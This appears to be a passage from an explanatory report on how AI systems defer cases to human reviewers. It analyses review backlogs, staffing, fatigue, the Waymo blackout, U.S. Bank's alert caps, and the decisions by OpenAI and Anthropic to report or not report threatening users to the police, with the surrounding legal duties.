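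The objection is that people meet deadlines by deciding badly. If the claimant's payment goes out automatically at 5 p.m., a caseworker who opens the file at 4.45 may refuse it to be safe. She may also ask for another document mainly because the request pauses the deadline. The agency's figures would then show that it acted on time, but the claimant would have been better off with a slower, more careful decision.

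England's emergency departments provide some evidence on both sides, although no AI was involved. They had a target to admit, transfer or discharge patients within four hours. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018) found that the target distorted medical decisions, with doctors admitting more patients to hospital at considerable cost. But patients affected by the target also waited less and were less likely to die, and the paper attributes the lower mortality mainly to the shorter waits. So the objection was correct about what doctors would do, but the deadline still seems to have helped patients. The result may not carry over to a dispute about someone's earnings, because emergency patients have unusually much to lose from waiting.

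The bank rule reduces the pressure by starting the time limit only after someone has judged the activity suspicious. That would work badly for the claimant, who goes without money during the review. The rule on extensions is more useful to copy. A bank can get more time for one stated reason, and only up to a fixed limit, so an analyst can't keep pausing the deadline by asking for more documents.

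It would also help to set separate deadlines for urgent support and the final decision. The agency could require someone to decide within 24 hours how much the claimant needs to live on this week, and allow longer to find out what she earned. If nobody meets the first deadline, the agency would pay the undisputed part of the benefit and pass the case to a more senior caseworker. Frequent lateness may mean that the agency has more cases than its staff can review. To check whether haste affects decisions, a manager could compare refusals made in the last hour before the deadline with earlier ones, and have a second caseworker recheck a sample of both without knowing when each was made.

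## When more cases are deferred than people can review

The benefits caseworkers in the previous section could miss their deadlines simply because the AI system defers too many cases to them, even if they have enough hours, on average, to review every case. How long cases wait depends on how many the system defers, how fast people review them, and whether the cases arrive together.

### How a small increase can double the wait

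Suppose an AI system handles 200 insurance claims an hour and defers some of them to one reviewer, who takes five minutes per claim on average and so can clear 12 an hour. If the system defers 3% of claims, she gets six an hour and is busy half the time. Almost twice as many would still be within her average capacity, but could cause delays.

When claims arrive at random and review times also vary at random, queueing theory gives the average time from deferral to decision, in hours:

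mean time = 1 / (12 − claims deferred per hour)

| Share deferred | Claims per hour | Reviewer busy | Mean time to a decision | Claims that take over an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | 0.2% |
| 5% | 10 | 83% | 30 minutes | 14% |
| 5.4% | 10.8 | 90% | 50 minutes | 30% |
| 5.7% | 11.4 | 95% | 100 minutes | 55% |
| 6% | 12 | 100% | No stable level | No stable level |

Raising the deferral rate from 5.4% to 5.7% adds only one claim every 100 minutes, but it doubles the average time a claim takes to clear. At 6%, claims arrive on average exactly as fast as the reviewer can clear them, and the backlog has no stable level because she can't save the idle time from quiet spells for when several claims arrive at once. At 7%, the backlog grows by two claims an hour, or 16 over an eight-hour shift.

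Claims have to wait because they arrive at irregular intervals and take varying amounts of time to review. If they came at perfectly even intervals and each took exactly five minutes, the reviewer could be busy 95% of the time and no claim would wait. Her idle time keeps the wait short, though a manager who sees her idle for half the day may want to give her more work. At a deferral rate of 6%, a second reviewer working from the same queue would cut the average time to under seven minutes.

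The formula and table rest on several assumptions:

- Claims arrive independently of one another, at the same average rate all day.
- Review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. If every review took exactly five minutes, the waiting time would halve, but it would still climb steeply near 6%.
- The reviewer takes claims in order, never takes a break and never slows down.
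- No claim leaves the queue without a decision.
- The figures are long-run averages. A queue that starts empty each morning may not reach them before she goes home.

Small errors in these assumptions matter most when the reviewer is already busy. If the system defers 5.4% of claims and tiredness slows her from 12 claims an hour to 11, the long-run average time rises from 50 minutes to five hours.

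### Deferring less when the queue is long

One response is to make the system defer fewer cases when reviewers fall behind. Saketos and colleagues, in their October 2026 paper from the Swedish university KTH, work out when this is worthwhile. In their setup, a language model answers questions that arrive one per round. The system either gives the user the model's answer or puts the question in a queue for human experts. Each round has a cost:

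cost = h × (questions in the queue) + r × (1 if the system defers) + e × (1 if it gives a wrong answer)

Here h is the cost of keeping one question waiting for a round, r is the cost of an expert's review, and e is the cost of a wrong answer. Any questions left at the end add the cost of waiting until the experts have cleared them. To keep the total as low as possible, the system should defer only when:

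e × P(model wrong) > r + expected future cost of adding a question to the queue

The right-hand side is the penalty for deferring one more case. It rises as the queue gets longer, whereas the learning-to-defer rule in the first section used a fixed penalty.

In the paper's main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 for each round a question waits. The experts finish a question in 35% of rounds. Suppose the model has a 40% chance of being wrong on the last question of a session, when there are no later questions to consider. The expected penalty for giving its answer is 0.40.

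- If the queue is empty, the marginal cost of deferral is about 0.31, so the question goes to the experts.
- If two questions are already waiting, it is about 0.48, so the user gets the model's answer.

The second user gets a less reliable answer to an equally difficult question because the experts are busy.

The system also has to estimate how often the model is wrong, using only the questions that an expert has reviewed. If it overestimated the model's accuracy on one type of question, it would stop deferring that type and might never get the reviews needed to correct the estimate. The KTH algorithm therefore treats the model as unreliable until enough reviews suggest otherwise.

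Saketos and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulations, using small language models on mathematics and medical exam questions. When experts couldn't answer each question before the next one arrived, the algorithm generally performed much better than methods that ignored the queue. When experts could keep up, no queue formed, so taking it into account made no difference. The results also suggest that a system shouldn't simply trust a model that seems sure. On the medical questions, even when the larger of the two main models gave the same answer in all 20 attempts, that answer was right only 79% of the time.

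Three assumptions limit what a deployer can conclude from these results. The first is that the experts are always right, however many questions they have answered that day. The second is that the queue has a maximum length, which was eight in the main experiments. Once it is full, the system can't defer any more cases, so the model's answer goes through even if it is almost certainly wrong. This default action is dangerous if the answer decides whether somebody gets their rent money. The third assumption is that all wrong answers are equally bad, so a deployer with both trivial and serious cases would have to change the formula.

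### Limits on each person's workload

According to Saketos and colleagues, Alves and colleagues (2024) use earlier estimates of each expert's errors to assign cases to several experts, each with their own workload limit.

Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, give each person or AI model a fixed share of the work. For example, a hospital might give 90% of tasks to a model and 10% to a human expert. The paper's rule assigns each case to the person or model with the highest expected accuracy after subtracting a "shadow price", which reflects how scarce their time is.

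Suppose a radiologist has a 92% chance of reading a certain scan correctly and the model has an 85% chance. If the shadow price is 0.10 for the radiologist and zero for the model, the radiologist's score is 0.82 and the model's is 0.85, so the model reads the scan. If the model had only a 70% chance, the radiologist would read it. The radiologist's time therefore goes to the scans where a human makes the most difference.

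These limits apply to long-run shares, so they don't prevent a backlog. In the insurance example, a 6% limit would exactly match the reviewer's capacity, but the backlog would still not settle at a stable level. She could also receive an hour's worth of claims in ten minutes.

A manager could learn from a high shadow price that hiring another radiologist would improve many decisions. But Wu and colleagues assume that capacity is "known and fixed", so their method finds the best use of existing staff, and someone else has to decide whether to hire more.

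### Reviewers who get tired

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, model a reviewer's accuracy as changing over the day instead of assuming it stays constant. In one of their examples, the reviewer starts at 90% accuracy, warms up to 100%, and then falls towards 70% as they review more cases. Each case sent to the reviewer adds to their fatigue, so the system has to weigh the benefit of deferring an early case against the reviewer's lower accuracy later. It might send a difficult case to a fresh reviewer in the morning but leave a similar one to the AI late in the day.

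When humans and AI split the work in the same proportions, this method was more accurate than earlier ones. But the reviewers were simulated, so the result shows only that planning for fatigue helps if people tire roughly as the simulation assumed. Some evidence suggests they do. In the study of radiologists described in the first section, accuracy on cancer-free mammograms fell during the morning. Zhang and colleagues also cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when about 50 is typical. One case can't show that fatigue caused the error, but hospitals should need little more evidence before they stop assigning anyone that many.

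The simulated reviewer doesn't recover until the next session, so the system can deal with tiredness only by sending more work to the AI. A hospital has better options, such as giving the reviewer a break or asking a colleague to take over. If the hospital relies on the system alone, a patient whose difficult scan arrives at 5 p.m. may get the AI's reading just because nobody planned for a second radiologist.

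### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis in the city treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day but also sent a "concentrated spike" of requests, which created a backlog. Cars waiting for an answer stood still at intersections and added to the traffic jams.

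Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's regulator that some traffic lights had gone dark by noon, but that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed their usual volume and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of needing outside help.

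The total of more than 1,500 counts stops, and one car could stop several times, though some accounts describe it as the number of stalled cars. Not every stop happened at a dark traffic light, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo's own crews or tow trucks retrieved most of the rest.

The backlog also affected the telephone line emergency services use to reach Waymo. The city's emergency department called the line 31 times, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the blackout.

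Philip Koopman, an expert on automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. A car that requests help at a dark intersection may be working as its designers intended, but someone at the company still has to plan for hundreds of cars requesting help at once and decide when to take them off the road. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it hadn't paused the service immediately because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations.

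### Why average staffing isn't enough

The queueing formula assumes that cases arrive independently. Suppose 800 cars each send a request for help about once every five hours, for unrelated reasons such as a fallen branch or a badly parked lorry. The remote staff get an average of about 27 requests every ten minutes, and more than 40 in fewer than 1% of those periods, so a team that can answer 40 in ten minutes will almost always keep up.

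If the traffic lights fail and every car sends one request within the same ten minutes, the team gets 800 requests, which would take it more than three hours to answer even if no others came in. The requests arrive together because they have a common cause, even though the cars are as reliable and the staff as fast as before. An insurer has the same problem if all the houses it covers stand beside one river, because a single flood could damage them all.

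In traffic, the backlog can also create more work. Bryant Walker Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. If five cars are stuck in a line, answering the fifth car's request doesn't help until the first has moved, but a system that treats each request separately may not account for that. He also suggests, noting that this is speculation, that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays much worse than the staff shortage alone would.

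At the time of the hearing, Waymo had about 70 remote operators for roughly 3,000 cars nationwide, or about one for every 43 cars, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). If not all 70 work at the same time, each operator on duty has more cars to cover. Myrna Melgar, who chaired the hearing, told KQED that Waymo's support was adequate "for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster.

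A company can prepare for one bad evening without keeping hundreds of people idle all year. It can train other employees to help, arrange for extra staff at short notice, or withdraw cars before the requests pile up. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). From July 2026, California law requires operators to staff a telephone line on which emergency workers can reach a human within 30 seconds. That limit doesn't cover requests from cars, but a company still needs spare capacity to meet it during a blackout.

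### What Waymo changed

Waymo explained that it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when it had fewer cars, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It has since made several changes:

- A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights now triggers an internal alert, so that staff can respond sooner.
- Staff can mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars more information and reduces the number of requests.
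- Waymo told the hearing that it had created a triage system for operational problems and given its emergency hotline staff more training.
- It also said that it had improved its ability to add staff during major incidents, but it gave no numbers.

Marking the area is probably the most useful of these for this kind of event, because a human decides once that the power is out instead of answering hundreds of nearly identical questions. It also gives the cars a better reason to go ahead than the remote staff being busy.

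It still means fewer human checks at dark intersections, so it matters how well the cars manage without them. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence, but Waymo didn't report how many a human had first confirmed were safe. The total therefore can't show how safely the cars cross by themselves.

Waymo has also paused its service during other emergencies. It did so in San Francisco on 18 November 2026, after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Five days later it announced a pause across the Bay Area ahead of forecast storms (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). Floods are a different problem from dark traffic lights, and it is unclear whether the remote staff were overloaded in November. But taking cars off the road before a storm prevents requests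 that staff might otherwise have to answer. Passengers lose their rides, though a cancelled trip is easier to deal with than a car blocking an ambulance.

### The alert caps at U.S. Bank

U.S. Bank, one of the largest banks in the United States, hid its backlog of suspicious transactions by limiting how many alerts its software produced. The software used rules to look for signs of money laundering and sent alerts to investigators. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), the bank set the software to produce a fixed number of alerts each month from at least 2009 until July 2014, with caps on the six rules that generated the most.

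The caps suited the size of the staff. For much of that time, the bank had only 25 to 30 investigators, and it still had only 30 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. An employee wrote in notes that the number of alerts the staff worked on depended "solely on staffing levels".

To find out what it was missing, the bank had investigators review a sample of transactions just below the cut-off as if the software had produced alerts. In November 2011, staff concluded that about half of the transactions sampled over the past year had led to a report to the government. This suggests that the cut-off was in the wrong place, although the rate was probably lower among suppressed transactions further below it. Some employees wanted to lower the cut-off, but the bank kept the caps and, in April 2012, stopped the testing.

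In the KTH research's terms, the bank had cut off its only regular source of expert answers about the cases it wasn't deferring. Suppressed alerts also never joined the backlog or started a review that could lead to a filing deadline, so a manager who looked only at the queue might have thought the investigators were keeping up.

In December 2009 the officer in charge of the bank's anti-money-laundering work warned the chief compliance officer that staff were "stretched dangerously thin", and in April 2010 asked to discuss hiring more. The chief compliance officer instead limited the monitoring to what the existing staff could handle. FinCEN concluded that a bank doesn't meet its duty by appointing an officer who lacks the authority, resources or time to do the job. Any owner of a case needs much the same authority, resources and time. The section "Who answers for a deferral that goes wrong"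 covers the personal penalty on the bank's executive.

Alerts also disappeared for reasons other than the caps. If an account had produced an alert in the past 90 days, some rules couldn't produce another, however suspicious the new activity was. In June 2013, more than 57,000 customers (possibly including duplicates) triggered alerts over wire transfers, and the bank reviewed fewer than 100 of them to decide whether the activity was suspicious.

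The bank later reviewed old transactions, mostly in six-month samples, and filed 2,121 late reports on more than $700 million of suspicious activity. The suppressed alerts accounted for 1,528 of the reports and over $310 million. The rest came from high-risk customers and from money transfers that the bank hadn't monitored properly. A review of the whole period would have found many more.

FinCEN set the penalty at $185 million. The bank could satisfy it by paying $70 million to the Treasury, as long as its parent company also paid what it owed under an agreement with prosecutors, including a $528 million forfeiture. The OCC, the bank's main regulator, imposed a separate $75 million penalty. The penalties covered several failings, so nobody can tell how much the caps alone cost the bank.

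### Whether staffing should limit deferrals

According to the KTH research, a system should defer less when its experts are busy. FinCEN, starting from different premises, told banks that it considered staffing-based caps on alerts reckless.

| Premise | Saketos and colleagues' model | Waymo, December 2025 | U.S. Bank, 2009–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the deployer add reviewers? | No | Hard to do in an hour, possible beforehand | Yes, it had years |
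| Who bears the cost of errors and delays? | One total covers every cost | Largely other people on the road and people waiting for help | Largely victims of crime and the public |
| Does the deployer disclose the trade-off? | The formula states every cost | In part, after questions from the regulator | No, the bank hid it |

When an answer is due within an hour, there is no time to add reviewers, so it makes sense to ask which cases need the available people most. U.S. Bank, however, had years to hire more reviewers and chose not to. Using a queue-aware system permanently is dangerous because it keeps the backlog short however few reviewers there are, and a short backlog gives managers no reason to hire. The harm is hidden in the answers the AI gave because no reviewer was free.

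Banks can't investigate every odd transaction. Every threshold reflects some judgement about cost, and thousands of weak alerts would leave investigators less time for serious ones. But FinCEN criticised the bank for failing to monitor according to risk, not for failing to carry out unlimited reviews. You can tell whether a bank sets its threshold by risk or by staffing from what it does when its own sample shows that it is missing a lot. If it sets the threshold by risk, it will lower it, even if that means hiring.

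The KTH formula adds up the costs of reviews, delays and errors as if one party bore them all. U.S. Bank saved on salaries, while other people bore most of the harm from crimes it didn't report. A deployer in that position may set the cost of an error too low. In the KTH experiments, the cost of sending a question to the experts is never below about 0.31, even when the queue is empty. If the deployer counted only 0.30 of the true error cost of 1, the system would never defer, even when it put the probability of error at 100%. One purpose of a large penalty is to make the bank bear more of the cost of errors.

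U.S. Bank also took steps to keep the OCC from learning about the caps, and its chief compliance officer removed references to them from a presentation for the chief executive. Waymo was more open, but only after some delay. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company treated the number of stops as confidential at a hearing in January 2026. Waymo released the number three weeks later. In March it still declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic, according to SFCTA.

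Disclosure gives a regulator the chance to object before people are harmed. Disclosure alone wouldn't have excused U.S. Bank, because a declared cap would still have left suspicious transactions unreported. The OCC had warned the bank more than once against limiting its monitoring to match its staffing.

A deployer can reasonably defer less for a few hours if it also checks for the resulting mistakes and acts on what it finds. The insurer could let its system defer fewer claims whenever more than ten are waiting for review, and tell a manager each time this happens. The next morning, staff would recheck a random sample of the claims that the AI decided only because the reviewer was busy, and correct any mistakes. If the sample turned up many mistakes, they would recheck the rest. If the queue passed ten on more than, say, five days a month, the insurer would hire another reviewer. This works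 only for decisions that people can reverse. The insurer can reopen a claim the next day, but if a self-driving car wrongly pulls out in front of a lorry, a later review can't undo the crash.

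## Passing a case upward or to outside authorities

A reviewer with plenty of time may still be unable to finish a case, because it needs a decision she has no power to make or an action that only the police can take. She then has to escalate it. Her organisation can prepare by settling four things in advance:

- the **trigger**, meaning the facts that oblige the owner to pass the case on
- the **next receiver**, including who stands in at night
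- the **power to stop**, meaning who may decide that the case goes no further
- the **record** of what people knew, what they decided and why.

Suppose a customer tells a bank's chatbot that he will burn down his local branch. The bank might require any employee who reads a threat against a named place to send it to the duty security manager. Only the manager may stop the case, and she must write down her reason and keep a copy of the message.

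Each person who must approve a case can also stop it, which is easy to overlook because adding senior people to a path looks like extra care. If three managers must approve a case in turn, and each independently approves 80% of the serious cases they see, only about half of serious cases get through (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). If any one of the three can send a case on, nearly all serious cases get through, but so do more false alarms.

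### Reports to people who never agreed to receive them

Management can order someone inside the organisation to respond to a case, but a police force hasn't promised to respond to a chatbot company's referrals. The company can't see the force's queue or set a deadline for its response. Under an acceptance rule, the company would remain responsible for the case until an officer took it on, which might never happen. The company can at least find the right force, send enough detail for an officer to act on, get a name or reference number, and keep somebody available to answer questions.

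A report is also hard to withdraw, as with the gun alert at Kenwood High School. A mistaken report about a chatbot user could bring armed officers to a private house.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to one of the lawsuits described in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning". Human reviewers then had to decide whether the account broke OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. The Wall Street Journal, which first revealed the episode, reported that about a dozen employees discussed it and that some favoured alerting the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but did not alert the police.

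On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five pupils and an education assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting. It discovered that she had used a second account once her name was public.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not reported the case to the police because its human reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold. OpenAI calls such a report a "referral", but it is an escalation because human reviewers already hold the case.

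"Imminent" is the harder part of that test to meet. Someone thinking in June about an attack the following winter may be dangerous without being about to act. The ban ended the conversations OpenAI was watching, which made the company less likely to notice if the danger became imminent. Somebody would then have needed to keep the case open or give it to people who could check on her in person.

O'Leary's letter set out several changes:

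- Mental health and behavioural experts now help to assess difficult cases.
- A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will report them.
- OpenAI would set up direct points of contact with the Canadian police.
- It would get better at spotting banned users who return, and periodically review the thresholds its automated systems use.

O'Leary wrote that, under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June. The company had begun refining the criteria with outside experts "several months" before the letter. Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect but got no answer. If OpenAI relaxed its criteria before the shooting, it could have used the new ones to recheck accounts it had recently banned for violence. Any organisation that lowers a threshold should consider rechecking cases it closed under the old one,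 starting with the most serious.

### Who decided not to tell the police

The plaintiffs say that OpenAI's own reviewers found the threat credible and recommended contacting the police, but their accounts differ on who refused. British Columbia's complaint blames the company's leadership, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. A complaint by Deidre Rushlow, a teacher at the school, alleges that Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, or someone under him made the decision, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, ratified it. Rushlow makes this claim "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when they think something is true but can't yet prove it.

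Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part. He said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that political and public relations factors play no role. He did not say who made the decision. No court has made findings on the question.

OpenAI's internal review records could settle it. *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US* (Capriel, 2026) reports that the province cites these records as one reason to keep its case in California. A good record would show who read the conversations, what each person recommended, who made the final decision and why. It would protect both a reviewer who was overruled and a manager who had a sound reason for saying no.

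### The lawsuits

The parents of a critically wounded girl sued in March 2026, according to The Associated Press (2026). Families of seven victims sued in April, and 30 people who were at the school filed complaints on 2 September. British Columbia sued on 21 September, according to *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California* (Mall, 2026), which includes the attorney general's statement. The provincial government had earlier announced that it was hiring lawyers, but only to explore its options.

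The province accuses OpenAI of negligence, aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and supplying a defective product. It wants OpenAI to change ChatGPT and to pay for a new school and other costs. According to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*, the province claims in its complaint that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's federal police force, "could have prevented the tragedy."

On 18 November OpenAI and Altman asked the judge to dismiss all 41 suits. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), they argued that the US Constitution protects chatbot conversations as speech and that they had no duty to alert the police. They also said none of the more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school and that, starting in November 2025, use of the account fell from about 30 messages a day to about three. The section "Who answers for a deferral that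 goes wrong" covers the general theories of liability.

OpenAI has separately asked for Canadian courts to hear the cases. According to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026), the company points out that the police officers, school officials and mental-health providers are in British Columbia, along with much of the evidence about what caused the shooting. The judge is due to hear the request on 17 December 2026.

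On 3 December a U.S. judge refused to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat logs secret, apart from passages such as instructions for making weapons. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked her to seal them. The public may soon be able to judge how alarming the conversations were, though readers who know about the shooting will find it hard to see them as the reviewers did in June 2025.

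### The Florida arrest

In autumn 2026, a report by Anthropic about a user of its chatbot Claude led to an arrest. On 26 September, a woman in Lee County, Florida, allegedly wrote to Claude that she would "shoot up" the county sheriff's office, and the next day mentioned a new gun. Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’* reports that Claude's safety systems flagged the entry and that a human reviewer judged the threat credible and reported it to the police. Deputies detained her at home without incident. She faces a second-degree felony charge, and no court has found her guilty.

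| | OpenAI, June 2025 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Credible and imminent planning of violence | A threat the reviewer judged credible |
| Next receiver | The RCMP, which OpenAI didn't contact | Police, with the case reaching the sheriff's office |
| Power to stop | Disputed in court | Not publicly known beyond the review team |
| Record | Internal files that the plaintiffs want | An arrest report that quotes the messages |
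| Result | A ban, and a second account | An arrest and a felony charge |

The case for reporting the Florida woman is fairly strong, because her alleged messages named a target and then mentioned a gun. But she says she was using Claude as a diary. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, the Florida law covers threats sent "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". If the only other person who saw the message was Anthropic's reviewer, the company's monitoring may have helped turn a private entry into a crime. It is for the court to decide whether the law applies in that situation.

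Anthropic's published standards are also inconsistent. Its privacy policy allows disclosure to prevent "serious harm to any person or to property", while its report on government requests uses the narrower test of danger of death or serious physical injury. That report excludes cases Anthropic sends to the police on its own initiative. A user can't tell from these documents what would lead Anthropic to report a case or how often it does so.

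A wider worry is that people will stop confiding in chatbots if they think the police may read what they write. *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) expresses this bluntly in its headline. Some of those people would benefit more from help than from a criminal charge, and a company that can contact only the police has no gentler option. It could ask local crisis teams whether they would accept such cases, at least when the user has no weapon and no named target.

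Some reports to law enforcement do not lead to charges. In August a Claude user in San Francisco threatened Anthropic's chief executive and claimed to have bought a rifle. Anthropic told the police, who did not arrest him. OpenAI reported a Florida man to the FBI after he wrote about killing his former girlfriend. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. Both cases come from news coverage, which tends to leave out cases where the police visited someone and found nothing wrong.

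### Tarasoff and the duty to protect

Part of the argument over OpenAI's silence concerns *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist wrote to the campus police asking them to detain him. They did, but released him when he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. According to her parents' complaint, the psychologist's superior then ordered staff to destroy copies of the letter and take no further action to detain Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

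The psychologist had recognised the danger and told an outside body, so a rule that only required him to report it would have changed nothing. The case went wrong afterwards, when the police let Poddar go and the superior allegedly stopped the escalation and got rid of the record.

California's Supreme Court ruled that the parents could sue the therapists. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People normally have no duty to control someone else's behaviour or to warn those it endangers.
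2. A special relationship with the dangerous person can create such a duty, and a therapist has one with a patient.
3. The therapist concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that the patient poses a serious danger of violence to another person.
4. That person's safety matters more than the patient's confidentiality.
5. The therapist must therefore use reasonable care to protect the intended victim, for instance by warning her or telling the police.

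Mark Stacey, whose wife was one of the victims at Tumbler Ridge, relies on this duty. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

**The special relationship.** OpenAI is right that a company with some 900 million users doesn't know them as a therapist knows a patient. If every chat created a special relationship, the company would owe a duty concerning all of them. The plaintiffs have a better argument if the relationship begins later, when staff open a flagged account, assess the user and decide what to do. By then the company knows something that perhaps nobody else does. British Columbia says in its complaint that OpenAI also had the shooter's name, email address and approximate location. A duty limited to reviewed accounts would be manageable, but a company could avoid it by reviewing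 no accounts. A law would therefore also have to require some review of serious flags.

Psychiatrists objected in *Tarasoff* that they can't reliably predict violence. The court answered that it required only reasonable care, and that the therapists in this case had predicted the violence. The objection is stronger against software that searches for a few killers among hundreds of millions of people. If 100 of 900 million users plan a mass attack in a given year, an automated system that catches 99 of them and wrongly flags one in every thousand other users will flag about 900,000 people who planned no attack.

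- The system flags about 900,000 harmless people, so only about one flag in 9,000 is correct.
- Human reviewers then dismiss 99.9% of the false flags and keep 80 of the 99 real ones. They would report 980 people, and about one in 12 would be planning an attack.

At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 150,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for about 80 people. OpenAI could afford that. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why sending automated flags straight to the police would be a bad idea, while sending cases that careful reviewers find credible might not be. Eleven unnecessary visits seem justified to stop one massacre if each is a calm conversation, but not if officers arrive with guns drawn.

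In hindsight, the massacre that followed OpenAI's ban of one account looks easier to predict than it was. The company has presumably banned many other users for violent content who harmed nobody. It would help if OpenAI published how many accounts it bans for violent content and how many of those it reports.

Poddar's target was easy to identify. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court found no duty to warn when a young offender had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood. California law now generally limits therapists' liability to serious threats against a "reasonably identifiable" victim. That helps OpenAI if, as it says, no message mentioned the school. The limit makes sense for warnings to victims, since nobody can telephone an unknown person, but it makes less sense for reports to the police, who can visit the user and ask about guns without knowing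 whom she might attack.

**Privacy.** OpenAI said it was protecting the shooter's privacy, but according to Tom's Hardware, its privacy policy allowed it to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public. A more serious argument against reporting is that it can lead to deaths. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared US states before and after they adopted duty-to-warn laws and found that mandatory ones raised homicides by about 5%. He suggests that some dangerous patients avoid treatment, or that therapists avoid treating them. One study of state laws is not conclusive, and a chatbot isn't treatment, but someone who stops confiding in ChatGPT may not start talking to a person instead.

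**Whether a report would have worked.** British Columbia's claim about a single telephone call is a reasonable guess. Eight months would have been plenty of time for the police to talk to Van Rootselaar and her family. In *Tarasoff*, though, the police talked to Poddar and that did not save his victim.

The argument therefore supports a duty to tell the police once a company's trained reviewers conclude that a user poses a credible threat to life, unless someone with the relevant expertise reads the same conversations and records a reason not to. If the plaintiffs' account is true, OpenAI's reviewers had concluded that a user posed such a threat. The argument doesn't support a duty to find every dangerous user.

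### Laws that set the trigger

A company that chooses its own threshold for escalating cases can set it high to avoid trouble or lower it after a scandal, but several laws limit that choice.

| Rule | Trigger | Must the company report? | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Information giving rise to a suspicion of a crime that threatens someone's life or safety | Yes, promptly | Police or judicial authorities in the EU country concerned |
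| US law on child sexual abuse material | Actual knowledge of apparent material | Yes, as soon as reasonably possible | The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) |
| US Stored Communications Act, emergency exception | A good-faith belief that there is an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury | No, but it may | A government body |

Article 18 applies to hosting services, which store information at their users' request. The crime may have happened, be happening now, or be likely to happen. If the service can't tell which country is concerned, it reports to the country where it is based or has its legal representative, to Europol (the EU's police agency), or to both.

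"Suspicion" is a lower bar than "credible and imminent planning". If Van Rootselaar had lived in Belgium, and OpenAI's reviewers had suspected that she was likely to shoot people, Article 18 would have required the company to report her without waiting until the attack was imminent. That assumes a chatbot counts as a hosting service, which is debatable because it stores what users type mainly to reply to them.

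The duty begins when the service "becomes aware" of the information, and the Act forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users. It is unclear whether an automated flag that no human has read makes a company aware. If it doesn't, a company might be legally safer leaving its flags unread, much as a bank could delay its filing deadline by ignoring alerts. A regulator could address this by requiring a human to read the most serious flags within a fixed time.

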